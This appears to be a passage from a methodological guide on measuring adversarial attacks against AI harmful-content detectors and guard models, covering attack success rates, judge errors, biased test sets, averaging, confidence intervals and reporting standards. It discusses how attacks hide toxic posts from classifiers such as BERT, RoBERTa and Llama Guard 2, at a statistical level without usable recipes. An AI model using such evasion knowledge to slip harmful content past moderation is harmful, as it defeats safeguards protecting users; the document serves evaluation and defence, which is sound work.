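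To correct for false alarms, the paper multiplies each attack success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that are harmful. In one comparison, the attack with the highest measured rate had the lowest rate after this correction. That attack tries many random variations of a request, up to 10,000 in these tests, so even rare judge errors accumulate. If a judge wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless answers and its errors are independent, it has a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 1,000 harmless answers.

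Multiplying ASR by the judge's precision removes false alarms but doesn't restore the successes that the judge missed. Precision is TPR × a/ASR, where a is the true success rate, so the corrected rate is TPR × a. For systems A and B, the corrected rates would be 38% and 45%, although the true rate is 50% for both. The correction narrows the gap but doesn't close it, and it makes both systems look safer than they are.

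### Whether the altered text is still harmful

An evaluator doesn't need a judge to read a detector's label, but someone still has to check that the altered text is harmful. *TCAB* (2022), a collection of attacks on sentiment and abuse classifiers, includes a negative review in which an attack program replaced "amateurish" with "enthusiastic". The classifier changed its label to positive, as a human reader would.

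Such cases can make up a large part of the reported successes. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples*, people trying to fool a sentiment classifier changed its label in about half of cases. Other people then rated the altered texts and judged that only 58% of those that changed the label had kept their original sentiment. Counting only these would reduce the success rate from about 50% to 29%. In *HateBench*, 71.4% to 100% of the altered texts were still hateful, depending on the attack. This range excludes one attack that paraphrased the whole text.

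Suppose one attack gets 60% of posts past a detector and 95% of those are still harmful, while another gets 80% past and 60% of those are still harmful. The second has the higher attack success rate, but only 48% of its attempts produce a harmful post that the detector misses, compared with 57% for the first. Counting only the posts that stay harmful may understate the danger from an adaptive attack, because the attack program normally stops at the first alteration that changes the label. If that alteration destroys the post's meaning, a longer search might have found one that preserved it.

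Human checks are comparable only if annotators answer the same question. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) criticises studies for asking people how similar two texts are, and recommends asking whether the change preserved the meaning. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021), people tended to judge that the word substitutions did not preserve the meaning, and this held for every attack tested. In *TCAB*, annotators rated only how toxic the altered text was, while *HateBench* required the text to remain hateful towards the same group. If an attack turned a threat into a mild insult against someone else, the result might pass the *TCAB* check but would fail the *HateBench* one.

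The evaluator should check separately for each kind of content whether the altered texts are still abusive. Replacing a word may leave a string of slurs just as abusive but turn a veiled threat into nonsense. Counting that nonsense as a successful attack would exaggerate how easily veiled threats get past the detector.

### Which items each score covers

*Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Perturbations for Defending Word Substitution-based Attacks* (2021) follows the usual practice of calculating the attack success rate only from items that the detector classified correctly before the attack, so that clean accuracy doesn't confound the result. But a more accurate detector is then tested on more items, and the additional ones are probably harder.

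In the following invented example, two detectors face the same 1,000 harmful posts, of which 600 are plainly abusive and 400 are veiled.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain posts caught, then hidden by the attack | 500, then 100 (20%) | 500, then 90 (18%) |
| Veiled posts caught, then hidden by the attack | 100, then 70 (70%) | 300, then 180 (60%) |
| All posts caught, then hidden by the attack | 600, then 170 (28.3%) | 800, then 270 (33.8%) |

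Detector B withstands the attack better than detector A on both plain and veiled posts, yet the attack's overall success rate is higher against B. This is because veiled posts are easier to hide, and they make up three-eighths of the posts that B caught but only a sixth of those that A caught.

One remedy is to score each detector on all harmful posts. After the attack, A misses 57% of them and B misses 47%. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) also reports accuracy over all items, alongside the usual attack success rate. This gives both detectors the same denominator, but it favours the one with higher clean recall, because the score includes posts that each detector missed before the attack.

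Evaluators can instead use only the posts that both detectors caught. Suppose B caught everything that A caught, and the attack hides only 40 of the 100 veiled posts in this common set from B. The attack success rate on the common set is then 28.3% for A and (90 + 40)/600, or 21.7%, for B. This too favours the more accurate detector, because the common set includes every post that A caught narrowly but leaves out the 200 veiled posts that only B caught, perhaps many of them narrowly. The result also depends on which detectors are compared, because adding a weak one removes most of the difficult posts from the common set.

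Reweighting still scores each detector on the items it classified correctly, but gives each level of difficulty the same weight for all detectors. With weights of 60% for plain posts and 40% for veiled ones, as in the whole test set, the rate is 0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 70%, or 40.0%, for A and 34.8% for B. The weights affect the size of the gap and can change the ranking if each detector is better on a different kind of post. Broad categories also leave some bias. The veiled posts B caught probably include harder ones than those A caught, which makes B look worse than it is. If a detector caught only five veiled posts, its rate for them would be very uncertain but would still count for 40% of its score.

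| Method | Detector A | Detector B | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each detector's own correct items | 28.3% | 33.8% | Against the more accurate detector |
| All harmful items | 57.0% | 47.0% | For the more accurate detector |
| Items both got right | 28.3% | 21.7% | For the more accurate detector |
| Reweighted by difficulty | 40.0% | 34.8% | Against the more accurate detector, if categories are broad |

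Anyone can calculate the first three scores if the researchers publish the outcome for each item, and the fourth if they also publish the difficulty ratings. Totals are less useful. For example, *SemRoDe* (2024) reports how many attacks succeeded, failed or were skipped because the model was already wrong, but these totals are enough to calculate only the first two scores.

Different test sets share no items, so only reweighting can adjust for differences in their mix of difficulty. In an invented example, an attack hides 20% of plain posts and 60% of veiled posts in both news comments and tweets. Of the posts the detector caught before the attack, 80% of the news comments and 40% of the tweets are plain, so the attack success rates are 28% and 44%. Weighting plain and veiled posts equally gives a success rate of 40% for both sets.

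This works only if "veiled" means the same in both sets. The difficulty ratings should come from people or from detectors that aren't part of the comparison. If the evaluator rated posts by the confidence of one of the detectors being compared, the posts it barely classified correctly would count as difficult by definition, while another detector might classify the same posts easily.

### Test sets built from one model's mistakes

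Running an attack against every detector takes a lot of computation, so researchers often store the altered texts and reuse them. If they keep only texts that fooled a particular detector, the comparison is biased against that detector. Suppose two hypothetical detectors each classify 90% of texts correctly and make their errors independently. The first would score 0% on the texts it got wrong, while the second would still score 90% on them.

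Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured this bias with 18 language models and four ordinary test sets. They filtered the test sets with one model at a time, removing the items that simple classifiers could answer from that model's internal representation of the text. The remaining items were hard for all the models. On MNLI, where guessing would score about 33%, most models scored 80% to 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, no model scored above 45%.

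The models' ranking depended on the filter. When the filter came from the same pretrained model as the one being tested, that model usually fell several places and never rose. Stronger filters also left more items on which human annotators had disagreed, so errors and ambiguities in the labels affected the scores more.

Phang and colleagues found signs of the same bias in ANLI, whose annotators targeted specific models. In the two rounds aimed at RoBERTa-Large, most other models scored near chance, while RoBERTa-Large scored clearly below chance. Phang and colleagues still consider such test sets useful, but recommend testing a wide range of models and not using the targeted model to measure the set's difficulty.

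*NoisyHate* (2023) instead collects altered spellings of toxic words that people wrote online. These are closer to what moderators face, though people may have chosen them because filters at the time missed them.

### A toxicity study with 0% adversarial accuracy

*Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* reports 94.88% clean accuracy and 0.00% adversarial accuracy for an undefended BERT detector on Jigsaw, a set of human-written comments. It reports similar results for RoBERTa and on ToxiGen, a set of machine-generated statements about minority groups.

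The attack succeeded against BERT on 5,026 of 7,400 Jigsaw comments, or 67.9%. The paper used only these successes to find the parts of the network that the attack exploited, and an undefended detector must score close to zero on them. The paper doesn't specify which adversarial set it used to compare defences, but a baseline of 0.00% is hard to explain unless that set also contained only successful attacks.

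The last column of the table estimates accuracy under attack for all 7,400 texts, assuming the published clean accuracy applies to them. The lower figure in each range applies if the attack successes exclude texts the detector already got wrong, and the higher figure if they include them.

| Detector and data | Clean accuracy | Attacks that succeeded | Published adversarial accuracy | Estimate for all texts |
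|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Jigsaw | 94.88% | 67.9% | 0.00% | 27–32% |
| RoBERTa, Jigsaw | 94.45% | 32.6% | 0.00% | 62–67% |
| BERT, ToxiGen | 82.33% | 69.1% | 0.20% | 13–31% |
| RoBERTa, ToxiGen | 86.24% | 60.8% | 0.00% | 25–39% |

On Jigsaw, RoBERTa kept about twice as much of its accuracy as BERT, but their published adversarial accuracies are identical. A relative drop of 100% for both would reflect the choice of texts, not the strength of the detectors.

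The paper tested three defences: switching off two of the attention heads that the attack exploited, adversarial training, and adding attacked texts to the training data. The table gives adversarial accuracy, with clean accuracy in brackets.

| Defence | BERT, Jigsaw | RoBERTa, Jigsaw | BERT, ToxiGen | RoBERTa, ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads switched off | 66.0% (94.7%) | 73.1% (93.9%) | 29.1% (81.4%) | 29.8% (85.5%) |
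| Adversarial training | 42.7% (95.0%) | 69.0% (94.9%) | 35.0% (83.2%) | 38.7% (86.9%) |
| Attacked texts added | 65.8% (88.7%) | 59.1% (83.6%) | 45.3% (82.9%) | 58.9% (86.5%) |

Switching off heads gives the highest adversarial accuracy on Jigsaw, although for BERT it ties with adding attacked texts, which lowers clean accuracy by six points. On ToxiGen, switching off heads gives the lowest adversarial accuracy, and adding attacked texts gives the highest, by 10 and 20 points, without lowering clean accuracy. The paper attributes this difference to the detectors relying heavily on a single head for Jigsaw but on many heads for ToxiGen.

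That may be right, but the test favours any change to the detector. The original detector misclassified every stored text, so a modified version can hardly do worse. Even an undefended detector retrained from a different random start would probably classify some of them correctly, and its score would be a fairer baseline than 0.00%. The defended detectors also appear to have been tested on the stored texts rather than on a new attack aimed at them.

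The paper's results for the guard model Llama Guard 2 show how much the choice of attack can matter. Stored attacks made against the two ToxiGen detectors turned only 8% and 15% of its decisions from right to wrong, while an attack aimed directly at Llama Guard 2 succeeded on 80% of ToxiGen texts.

The two data sets also differed in class balance. Only 583 of the 7,400 Jigsaw comments were toxic, compared with about half of the ToxiGen texts. At least 88% of the successful Jigsaw attacks on BERT must therefore have made harmless comments look toxic, which is the opposite of evasion.

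The paper reports the effect of switching off heads when the share of toxic texts varies from 10% to 90%. On Jigsaw, as this share rose, the gain in adversarial accuracy shrank from 66.5 to 7.3 points for BERT and from 87.1 to 9.9 points for RoBERTa. The loss of clean accuracy grew from 0.9 to 18.6 points for BERT and from 1.7 to 36.9 points for RoBERTa.

Accuracy is a weighted average over toxic and harmless texts, so extending these nearly straight lines to 100% gives the gain on toxic texts alone. On Jigsaw, this gain is about zero for both detectors, so switching off heads corrected false alarms but recovered almost none of the toxic comments that the attack had hidden. On ToxiGen, the gain is about 13 points for BERT and 40 for RoBERTa. Switching off heads therefore protected better against evasion on ToxiGen, where it ranked last, than on Jigsaw, where it ranked first. The paper gives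 no such breakdown for the other two defences, so it is unclear which of the three protects best against evasion on either data set.

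## Averages, uncertainty and a worked comparison

Most robustness studies use several test sets and average the results. The choice of average can change which of two attacks looks stronger, even when the detector, the posts and the attack conditions are matched.

This section uses an invented example in which two attacks are run against one detector on two test sets, P and Q. Each set has 500 harmful posts, and the detector's threshold stays the same. Both attacks have the same limit on attempts and target only posts that the detector caught, so the relative drop in recall equals the attack success rate.

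| | Set P | Set Q |
|---|---|---|
| Clean recall | 95% (475 posts) | 60% (300 posts) |
| Recall under attack 1 | 76% (380 posts) | 30% (150 posts) |
| Recall under attack 2 | 57% (285 posts) | 45% (225 posts) |
| Relative drop, attack 1 | 20% | 50% |
| Relative drop, attack 2 | 40% | 25% |

### Four averages that disagree

| Average over P and Q | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
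| Mean relative drop | 35.0% | 32.5% | 1 |
| Relative drop of pooled recall | 31.6% | 34.2% | 2 |
| Mean absolute drop | 24.5 points | 26.5 points | 2 |
| Mean log-odds change | 1.52 | 1.63 | 2 |

The averages disagree because they weight the two sets differently. The mean relative drop gives each set half the weight. Since the detector caught fewer posts in Q, each post an attack hides there counts about 1.6 times (475/300) as much as one in P.

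Pooling puts all 1,000 posts together before calculating the drop. If n is the number of harmful posts in a set, A the clean recall and d the relative drop, the pooled result is

(n_P A_P d_P + n_Q A_Q d_Q) / (n_P A_P + n_Q A_Q)

This is also an average of the two relative drops, but each set is weighted by the number of posts the detector caught before the attack. P's weight is 475/775, or 61%. Attack 2 ranks ahead whenever P's weight exceeds 56%.

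Because the sets here are the same size, the mean absolute drop equals the pooled relative drop multiplied by the pooled clean recall (31.6% × 77.5% = 24.5 points). It must therefore agree with the pooled result, so the second and third rows of the table count as only one piece of evidence. Losing a percentage point near 95% changes the log-odds about five times as much as losing one near 50%, so comparing log-odds favours attack 2, which did most of its damage on P.

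Pooling also makes the result depend on how many posts the researchers happened to collect. If Q had 1,000 posts and the same recall rates, attack 1 would have the larger pooled relative drop, at 36.7% against 31.6% for attack 2.

A platform can choose the weights from its own traffic. If a share t of its harmful posts resembles P and the rest resembles Q, attack 1 hides 30 − 11t of every 100 posts and attack 2 hides 15 + 23t. Attack 1 is the greater threat when t is below 44%, and attack 2 is the greater threat when t is above 44%. If nobody knows the mix, equal weights are a defensible convention as long as the paper states them. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), which measures how much language models help beginners with biology problems, describes its overall effect as an equal-weight average across benchmarks.

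Whatever the weights, readers need the results for each set. They show that attack 2 is much stronger on P and attack 1 is much stronger on Q, which a single average can't show. An attacker who knows this can use attack 2 on posts like those in P and attack 1 on posts like those in Q, which would raise the mean relative drop to 45%, well above the average for either attack alone. Chai and colleagues allow for an attacker's choice of attack by listing each detector's worst result across four attacks.

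Published scores can also disagree in this way. Wang and Lin attacked an undefended model on two sets of multiple-choice questions about everyday reasoning, SIQA (1,954 questions) and CSQA (1,221 questions). Its accuracy fell from 71.2% to 58.0% on SIQA and from 59.9% to 48.2% on CSQA. The absolute drop is larger on SIQA (13.3 points against 11.6), but the relative drop is larger on CSQA (19.4% against 18.6%). With this many questions, both differences between the sets are small enough to be due to chance.

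### How precise each result is

A different sample of 500 posts would have given slightly different results. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends treating test items as a random draw from a much larger population and reporting a standard error with every score. For a proportion p measured on n items, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), and the 95% confidence interval is p ± 1.96 standard errors.

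For an attack success rate, n is the number of posts that the detector caught before the attack, since only those could be hidden. Attack 1 has a success rate of 20% ± 3.6 points on P (n = 475) and 50% ± 5.7 points on Q (n = 300). A detector with lower clean recall leaves fewer posts to attack, so the attack success rate is less precise even when the test sets are the same size.

Many test sets are smaller. Chai and colleagues used the hate-speech data set ETHOS, whose test portion has only 100 items. About 44 of these are hateful if the proportion is the same as in the full data set. If a detector caught 40 of those and an attack hid 8 of the 40 (invented figures), the attack's success rate would be 20% ± 12 points.

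The usual formula is also unreliable for samples this small. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of tests for which they knew the true accuracy. With 100 items, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. If an attack fails on every item, the formula gives an interval of zero width, as if the result were certain. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which stays between 0% and 100% and never has zero width. For 8 successes in 40 it runs from 10% to 35%, and for no successes in 30, from 0% to 11%.

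Wang and Lin criticise earlier studies for attacking only a small subset of each test set, and use the whole set instead. That improves precision, but the number of results can overstate the amount of information. If a researcher makes five altered versions of each post, the detector will tend to catch all five or miss all five. If results for the same post have a correlation of 0.5, the variance is three times what the formula assumes (1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3), so 1,500 results from 300 posts are worth about 500 independent ones. Miller found that allowing for related questions tripled the standard error on one reading-comprehension test, from 0.44 to 1.34.

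Repeating an experiment on the same test set measures variation between runs, but not the uncertainty that comes from the choice of examples. Chai and colleagues ran their experiment 20 times and compared detectors with a t-test. Their method, which averages a BERT detector's scores over several rewordings of a tweet, had a worst-case attack success rate of 31.9%, compared with 34.5% for the best competing method, and the difference was significant. But if the detectors initially classified about 90% of the 643 tweets correctly, the choice of tweets alone could give that 2.6-point difference a standard error of up to about 2.8 points.

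*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", which is performance on the fixed set of test questions, from "generalized accuracy", which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. According to *New Report*, a summary by NIST, the US standards agency that published the work, two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A claim that one kind of content is harder to protect is about the wider population, so its interval has to include the uncertainty from the choice of posts.

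### Comparing attacks on the same posts

Because both attacks target the same detector, they face exactly the same 475 posts in P and 300 in Q. A paired comparison uses this by checking, post by post, which attack succeeded. Suppose the results overlap as follows:

| Posts caught before the attack | Set P | Set Q |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden by both attacks | 80 | 60 |
| Hidden by attack 1 only | 15 | 90 |
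| Hidden by attack 2 only | 110 | 15 |
| Hidden by neither | 270 | 135 |

Posts with the same result under both attacks reveal nothing about which is stronger. If b posts fall to attack 1 only and c to attack 2 only, out of n, the difference in success rates is (b − c)/n, with a standard error of

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

On P, attack 2 leads by 95/475, or 20 points, with a 95% interval of ± 4.2 points. Treating the two success rates as unrelated would give ± 5.7 points. On Q, attack 1 leads by 25 ± 6.1 points. McNemar's test, the standard significance test for paired yes-or-no results, uses the same two counts to check whether a split as uneven as 15 to 110 could come from tossing a fair coin for each post.

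The averages are much less conclusive:

| Average | Attack 1 minus attack 2 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mean relative drop | +2.5 points | −1.2 to +6.2 |
| Relative drop of pooled recall | −2.6 points | −6.1 to +0.9 |
| Mean absolute drop | −2.0 points | −4.8 to +0.8 |
| Mean log-odds change | −0.11 | −0.24 to +0.01 |

Every interval includes zero. The four averages give different results for which attack is stronger, but there is too little data to tell using any of them. The researchers would need about 2,200 harmful posts in each set to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 2.5 points in the mean relative drop. The differences within each set are already far larger than chance could explain.

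Researchers can calculate such intervals without a formula by using the bootstrap, a resampling procedure. They draw 500 posts at random from P, allowing repeats, and 500 from Q in the same way. They keep each post's clean result together with its results under both attacks. They then recalculate every score from the new sample, repeat this 10,000 times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of each score's values.

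The bootstrap must resample whole posts with all their altered versions, because drawing the versions separately would make the interval too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) likewise resamples whole questions with all their paraphrases, because paraphrases of one question aren't independent. Bowyer and colleagues found that the bootstrap, like the usual formula, also gives intervals that are too narrow when there are few items, so using it on a 40-post sample doesn't avoid the problem.

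### A model with item difficulty

A mixed-effects logistic model analyses all the results together. Each post contributes three rows of data: its result without an attack, under attack 1 and under attack 2. The model for the probability p that the detector catches post i in condition k is

ln(p/(1 − p)) = β + δQᵢ + αₖ + γₖQᵢ + uᵢ

Qᵢ is 1 for posts in Q and 0 for posts in P. The starting level on P is β, and δ is the difference between the sets before any attack. The effect of attack k on P is αₖ, and the attack-by-test-set term, γₖ, is how much that effect differs on Q. Both are zero for unaltered posts. The last term, uᵢ, is how easy post i is to catch compared with others in its set, and is assumed to follow a normal distribution.

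Including uᵢ accounts for the relationship between the three results for a post. In *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), which tested whether models that read text and images change their answers under pressure, differences between items accounted for about 45% of the variation that the other terms left unexplained. Treating every row as independent would have ignored this. Estimated difficulties can also be useful in themselves. Keller and colleagues fitted a model of this kind to the answers of 22 language models, and NIST reports that on one science test the estimated difficulties were only weakly related to the question writers' difficulty labels. Anyone reweighting harmful posts by human ratings of "plain" and "veiled" can expect a similar mismatch.

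The attack-by-test-set term is easy to misread. If γ₁ is zero, attack 1 lowers the log-odds by the same amount on both sets, which is one definition of "equally damaging" and relies on the assumptions of the log-odds scale. Calculated directly from the recall figures, the drop in log-odds is 1.79 on P and 1.25 on Q, so γ₁ is +0.54, with a 95% interval of about 0.13 to 0.95. A researcher could report that attack 1 did significantly less damage on Q. Another could reach the opposite conclusion from the same posts, because the relative drop in recall was 50% on Q and only 20% on P, a gap that is also significant.

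Attack 2 is stronger on P and attack 1 is stronger on Q, and no change of scale can remove this crossover. The model can therefore support the claim that the ranking of these attacks depends on the test set, but it can't establish by itself which set attack 1 damaged more.

The model also makes assumptions that a robustness test can violate:

- An attack lowers the log-odds of every post in a set equally. *A Goodness-of-Fit Test for Mixed-Effects Logistic Regression* (2026) gives the formula for relaxing this with a "random slope", which lets the effect vary between groups of results, and a test of whether the model fits. If each attack runs only once on each post, though, there is little data from which to estimate how the effect varies.
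- Posts have the same spread of difficulty in both sets, as any comparison of log-odds changes assumes.
- Once a post's difficulty is known, its three results are independent. This is false if the attacks target only posts that the detector caught, since a post missed at the start is then certain to count as missed afterwards. It is safer to fit the model only to the 775 posts caught at the start, with "hidden" or "not hidden" as the outcome and two rows per post.

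Sometimes the software can't find a stable estimate. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), which compared programs that let language models work as agents, none of the three statistical models with an interaction term met the software's strict criterion for convergence. The paper reported this and kept the results because the remaining error was small. A worse problem is that if an attack hides every post in one set, the estimated effect is infinite. *LLM Novice Uplift* switched to a method that penalises extreme estimates when this kind of problem occurred. Replacing the yes-or-no results with a normal approximation doesn't solve the problem. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) warns that such approximations are particularly misleading when scores are close to 0% or 100%.

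With one detector and two attacks, the paired counts are just as useful for most questions and are easier to check. The model is worth fitting when there are many detectors, attacks or kinds of content. For example, *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) used such a model to analyse 20,812 attacks that varied in their instructions, type of risk and target model.

### Two defences with different clean recall

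Suppose the company behind the detector tries two defences on set Q. It sets the thresholds of the original detector and the two defended versions so that each flags 1% of the same harmless posts, and it runs attack 1 from scratch against each.

| Detector | Clean recall | Recall under attack | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60% | 30% | 50% |
| Defence A | 66% | 42% | 36% |
| Defence B | 54% | 45% | 17% |

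Ranking by relative drop would misleadingly put B far ahead. On a graph with clean recall on the horizontal axis and recall under attack on the vertical axis, A lies above and to the right of the original, so it catches more posts with or without an attack. B lies above and to the left of the original, so it catches more altered posts but fewer ordinary ones. Detectors with the same relative drop lie on a straight line through the origin, and a detector can move to a steeper line, which represents a smaller relative drop, just by losing clean recall.

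One defence is better than another only if, at the same false-positive rate, it is at least as good on both axes and better on one. By these figures, A is better than the original, but neither A nor B is better than the other, because A catches more unaltered posts and B catches more altered ones. The choice between them depends on how many harmful posts people alter. If a share q are altered, A catches 66 − 24q of every 100 harmful posts and B catches 54 − 9q, so B catches more than A only if q is above 80%. B catches more than the original detector once q passes 29%.

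"At least as good" also has to allow for sampling error. B's lead over A under attack is 3 points, or 15 posts out of 500, with an interval of about ± 6 points if the results are unrelated. These data don't show that B is more robust than A, or that A is as robust as B. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* sets in advance the largest difference it will treat as negligible. A company could do the same by deciding before the test that a loss of up to 2 points is acceptable, then checking whether the whole interval lies above −2.

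TTSO++, a defence in Wang and Lin's benchmark, makes a model less overconfident during training, and its position on such a graph depends on the test set. On SIQA it raised both clean accuracy, from 71.2% to 72.2%, and accuracy under attack, from 58.0% to 63.0%. On CSQA it raised accuracy under attack from 48.2% to 50.9% but lowered clean accuracy from 59.9% to 58.9%, a loss of just 11 questions out of 1,221. The defended model would answer more CSQA questions correctly than the undefended one only if attackers altered more than about 26% of them.

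Chai and colleagues' full system, which combines five detectors, beat its closest competitor against a new attack on the rumour tweets. Its accuracy after the attack was 82.9%, compared with 82.1% for the competitor, and the attack success rate was 13.2%, compared with 15.4%. Dividing each accuracy by the survival rate (100% minus the attack success rate) gives implied clean accuracies of about 95.5% and 97.0%, so the competitor may have been better on ordinary tweets. But for the single-model detectors in the same study, such estimates were off by as much as 1.7 points, which is more than the gap between these two systems, so their order is uncertain.

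### A procedure for each question

We can find out which of two attacks is stronger by running both on the same detector and posts, with the same limit on attempts and the same rule for success, then counting, for each test set, the posts that only one attack hid. If the same attack hides more posts on every set, it also does better on any weighted average, so we don't need to choose a score. If the stronger attack differs between sets, as it does between P and Q, that difference is the result to report. Averaging is appropriate only if the weights can come from a known mix of posts.

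To compare two defences, an evaluator can match their false-positive rates on the same harmless posts, run the attack separately against each defence, and plot clean recall against robust recall for each test set. If each defence is better on one axis, the evaluator can also report the share of altered posts at which the better choice switches from one defence to the other.

Which of two kinds of content is harder to protect depends on what "harder to protect" means. If it means that more harmful posts get through, the relevant measure is recall under attack at the company's actual threshold. Attack 1 leaves 24% of P and 70% of Q undetected, and attack 2 leaves 43% and 55%, so Q is harder to protect against both. If it means that the attack itself does more damage, every scale gives the same answer when one set's recall starts at least as high and ends at least as low as the other's. Neither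 attack meets that condition here, but attack 2 still damages P more by absolute drop, relative drop, change in log-odds and growth in errors. For attack 1, the first two measures show more damage to Q and the last two show more damage to P, so the question stays open unless the detector's scores for individual posts, or results from many other detectors, can settle it.

### What a paper should report

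The following table has the minimum for one attack, filled in for attack 1. All the numbers are invented.

| For each test set | Set P | Set Q |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful posts | 500 | 500 |
| Caught before and after the attack | 380 | 150 |
| Caught before, missed after | 95 | 150 |
| Missed before, caught after | 0 (not attacked) | 0 (not attacked) |
| Missed before and after | 25 | 200 |
| Attack success rate, with 95% interval | 20% (17–24%) | 50% (44–56%) |
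| Harmless posts flagged | 40 of 2,000 | 20 of 2,000 |
| Attempts allowed per post | 100 | 100 |
| Hidden posts still harmful, in a human check | 48 of 50 | 47 of 50 |
| Posts excluded from the analysis | 0 | 0 |

Readers can calculate every score in this section from the first five rows. The table should also include exclusions because they can be numerous and may not be random. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* reports losing 1,688 of 22,500 planned attacks (7.5%) to failed model responses. A paper that gives an average should also give the weights and say whether the interval accounts for the choice of posts, repeated runs, or both.

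A file with the result for each post is better still, because paired tests and reweighting require it. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that such files should be mandatory, partly because they let others check whether individual items work as intended and whether formatting quirks or contaminated training data affected the scores. If the posts are too harmful to publish, researchers can replace them with ID numbers.

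### When a paper gives only a relative drop

A relative drop d means that robust recall is (1 − d) times clean recall. Since clean recall can't exceed 100%, robust recall can't exceed 1 − d, and the absolute drop can't exceed d. If a paper reports a 35% relative drop but not the clean recall, the detector catches at most 65% of harmful posts under attack. If other evidence puts clean recall at 80% or more, robust recall is between 52% and 65%. If the attack was a fixed transformation, which can also make the detector catch posts it had missed, the relative drop is a lower limit on the attack success rate.

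When two attacks are tested on the same detector and the same posts, the relative drops in recall still show which attack is stronger. When the detectors differ, a large enough gap between their drops can show which one catches more harmful posts under attack. If one detector's recall drops by 10% and another's by 60%, the second catches at most 40% of harmful posts under attack. The first catches more than that as long as its clean recall is above about 44%. With drops of 30% and 40%, the first would need a clean recall above about 86% to be certain of catching more than the second.

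A reader can conclude much less from an average of relative drops. A mean of 35% over two test sets could come from drops of 20% and 50%, or of 0% and 70%. The reader also can't calculate an uncertainty interval for the mean without knowing how many posts each result is based on.
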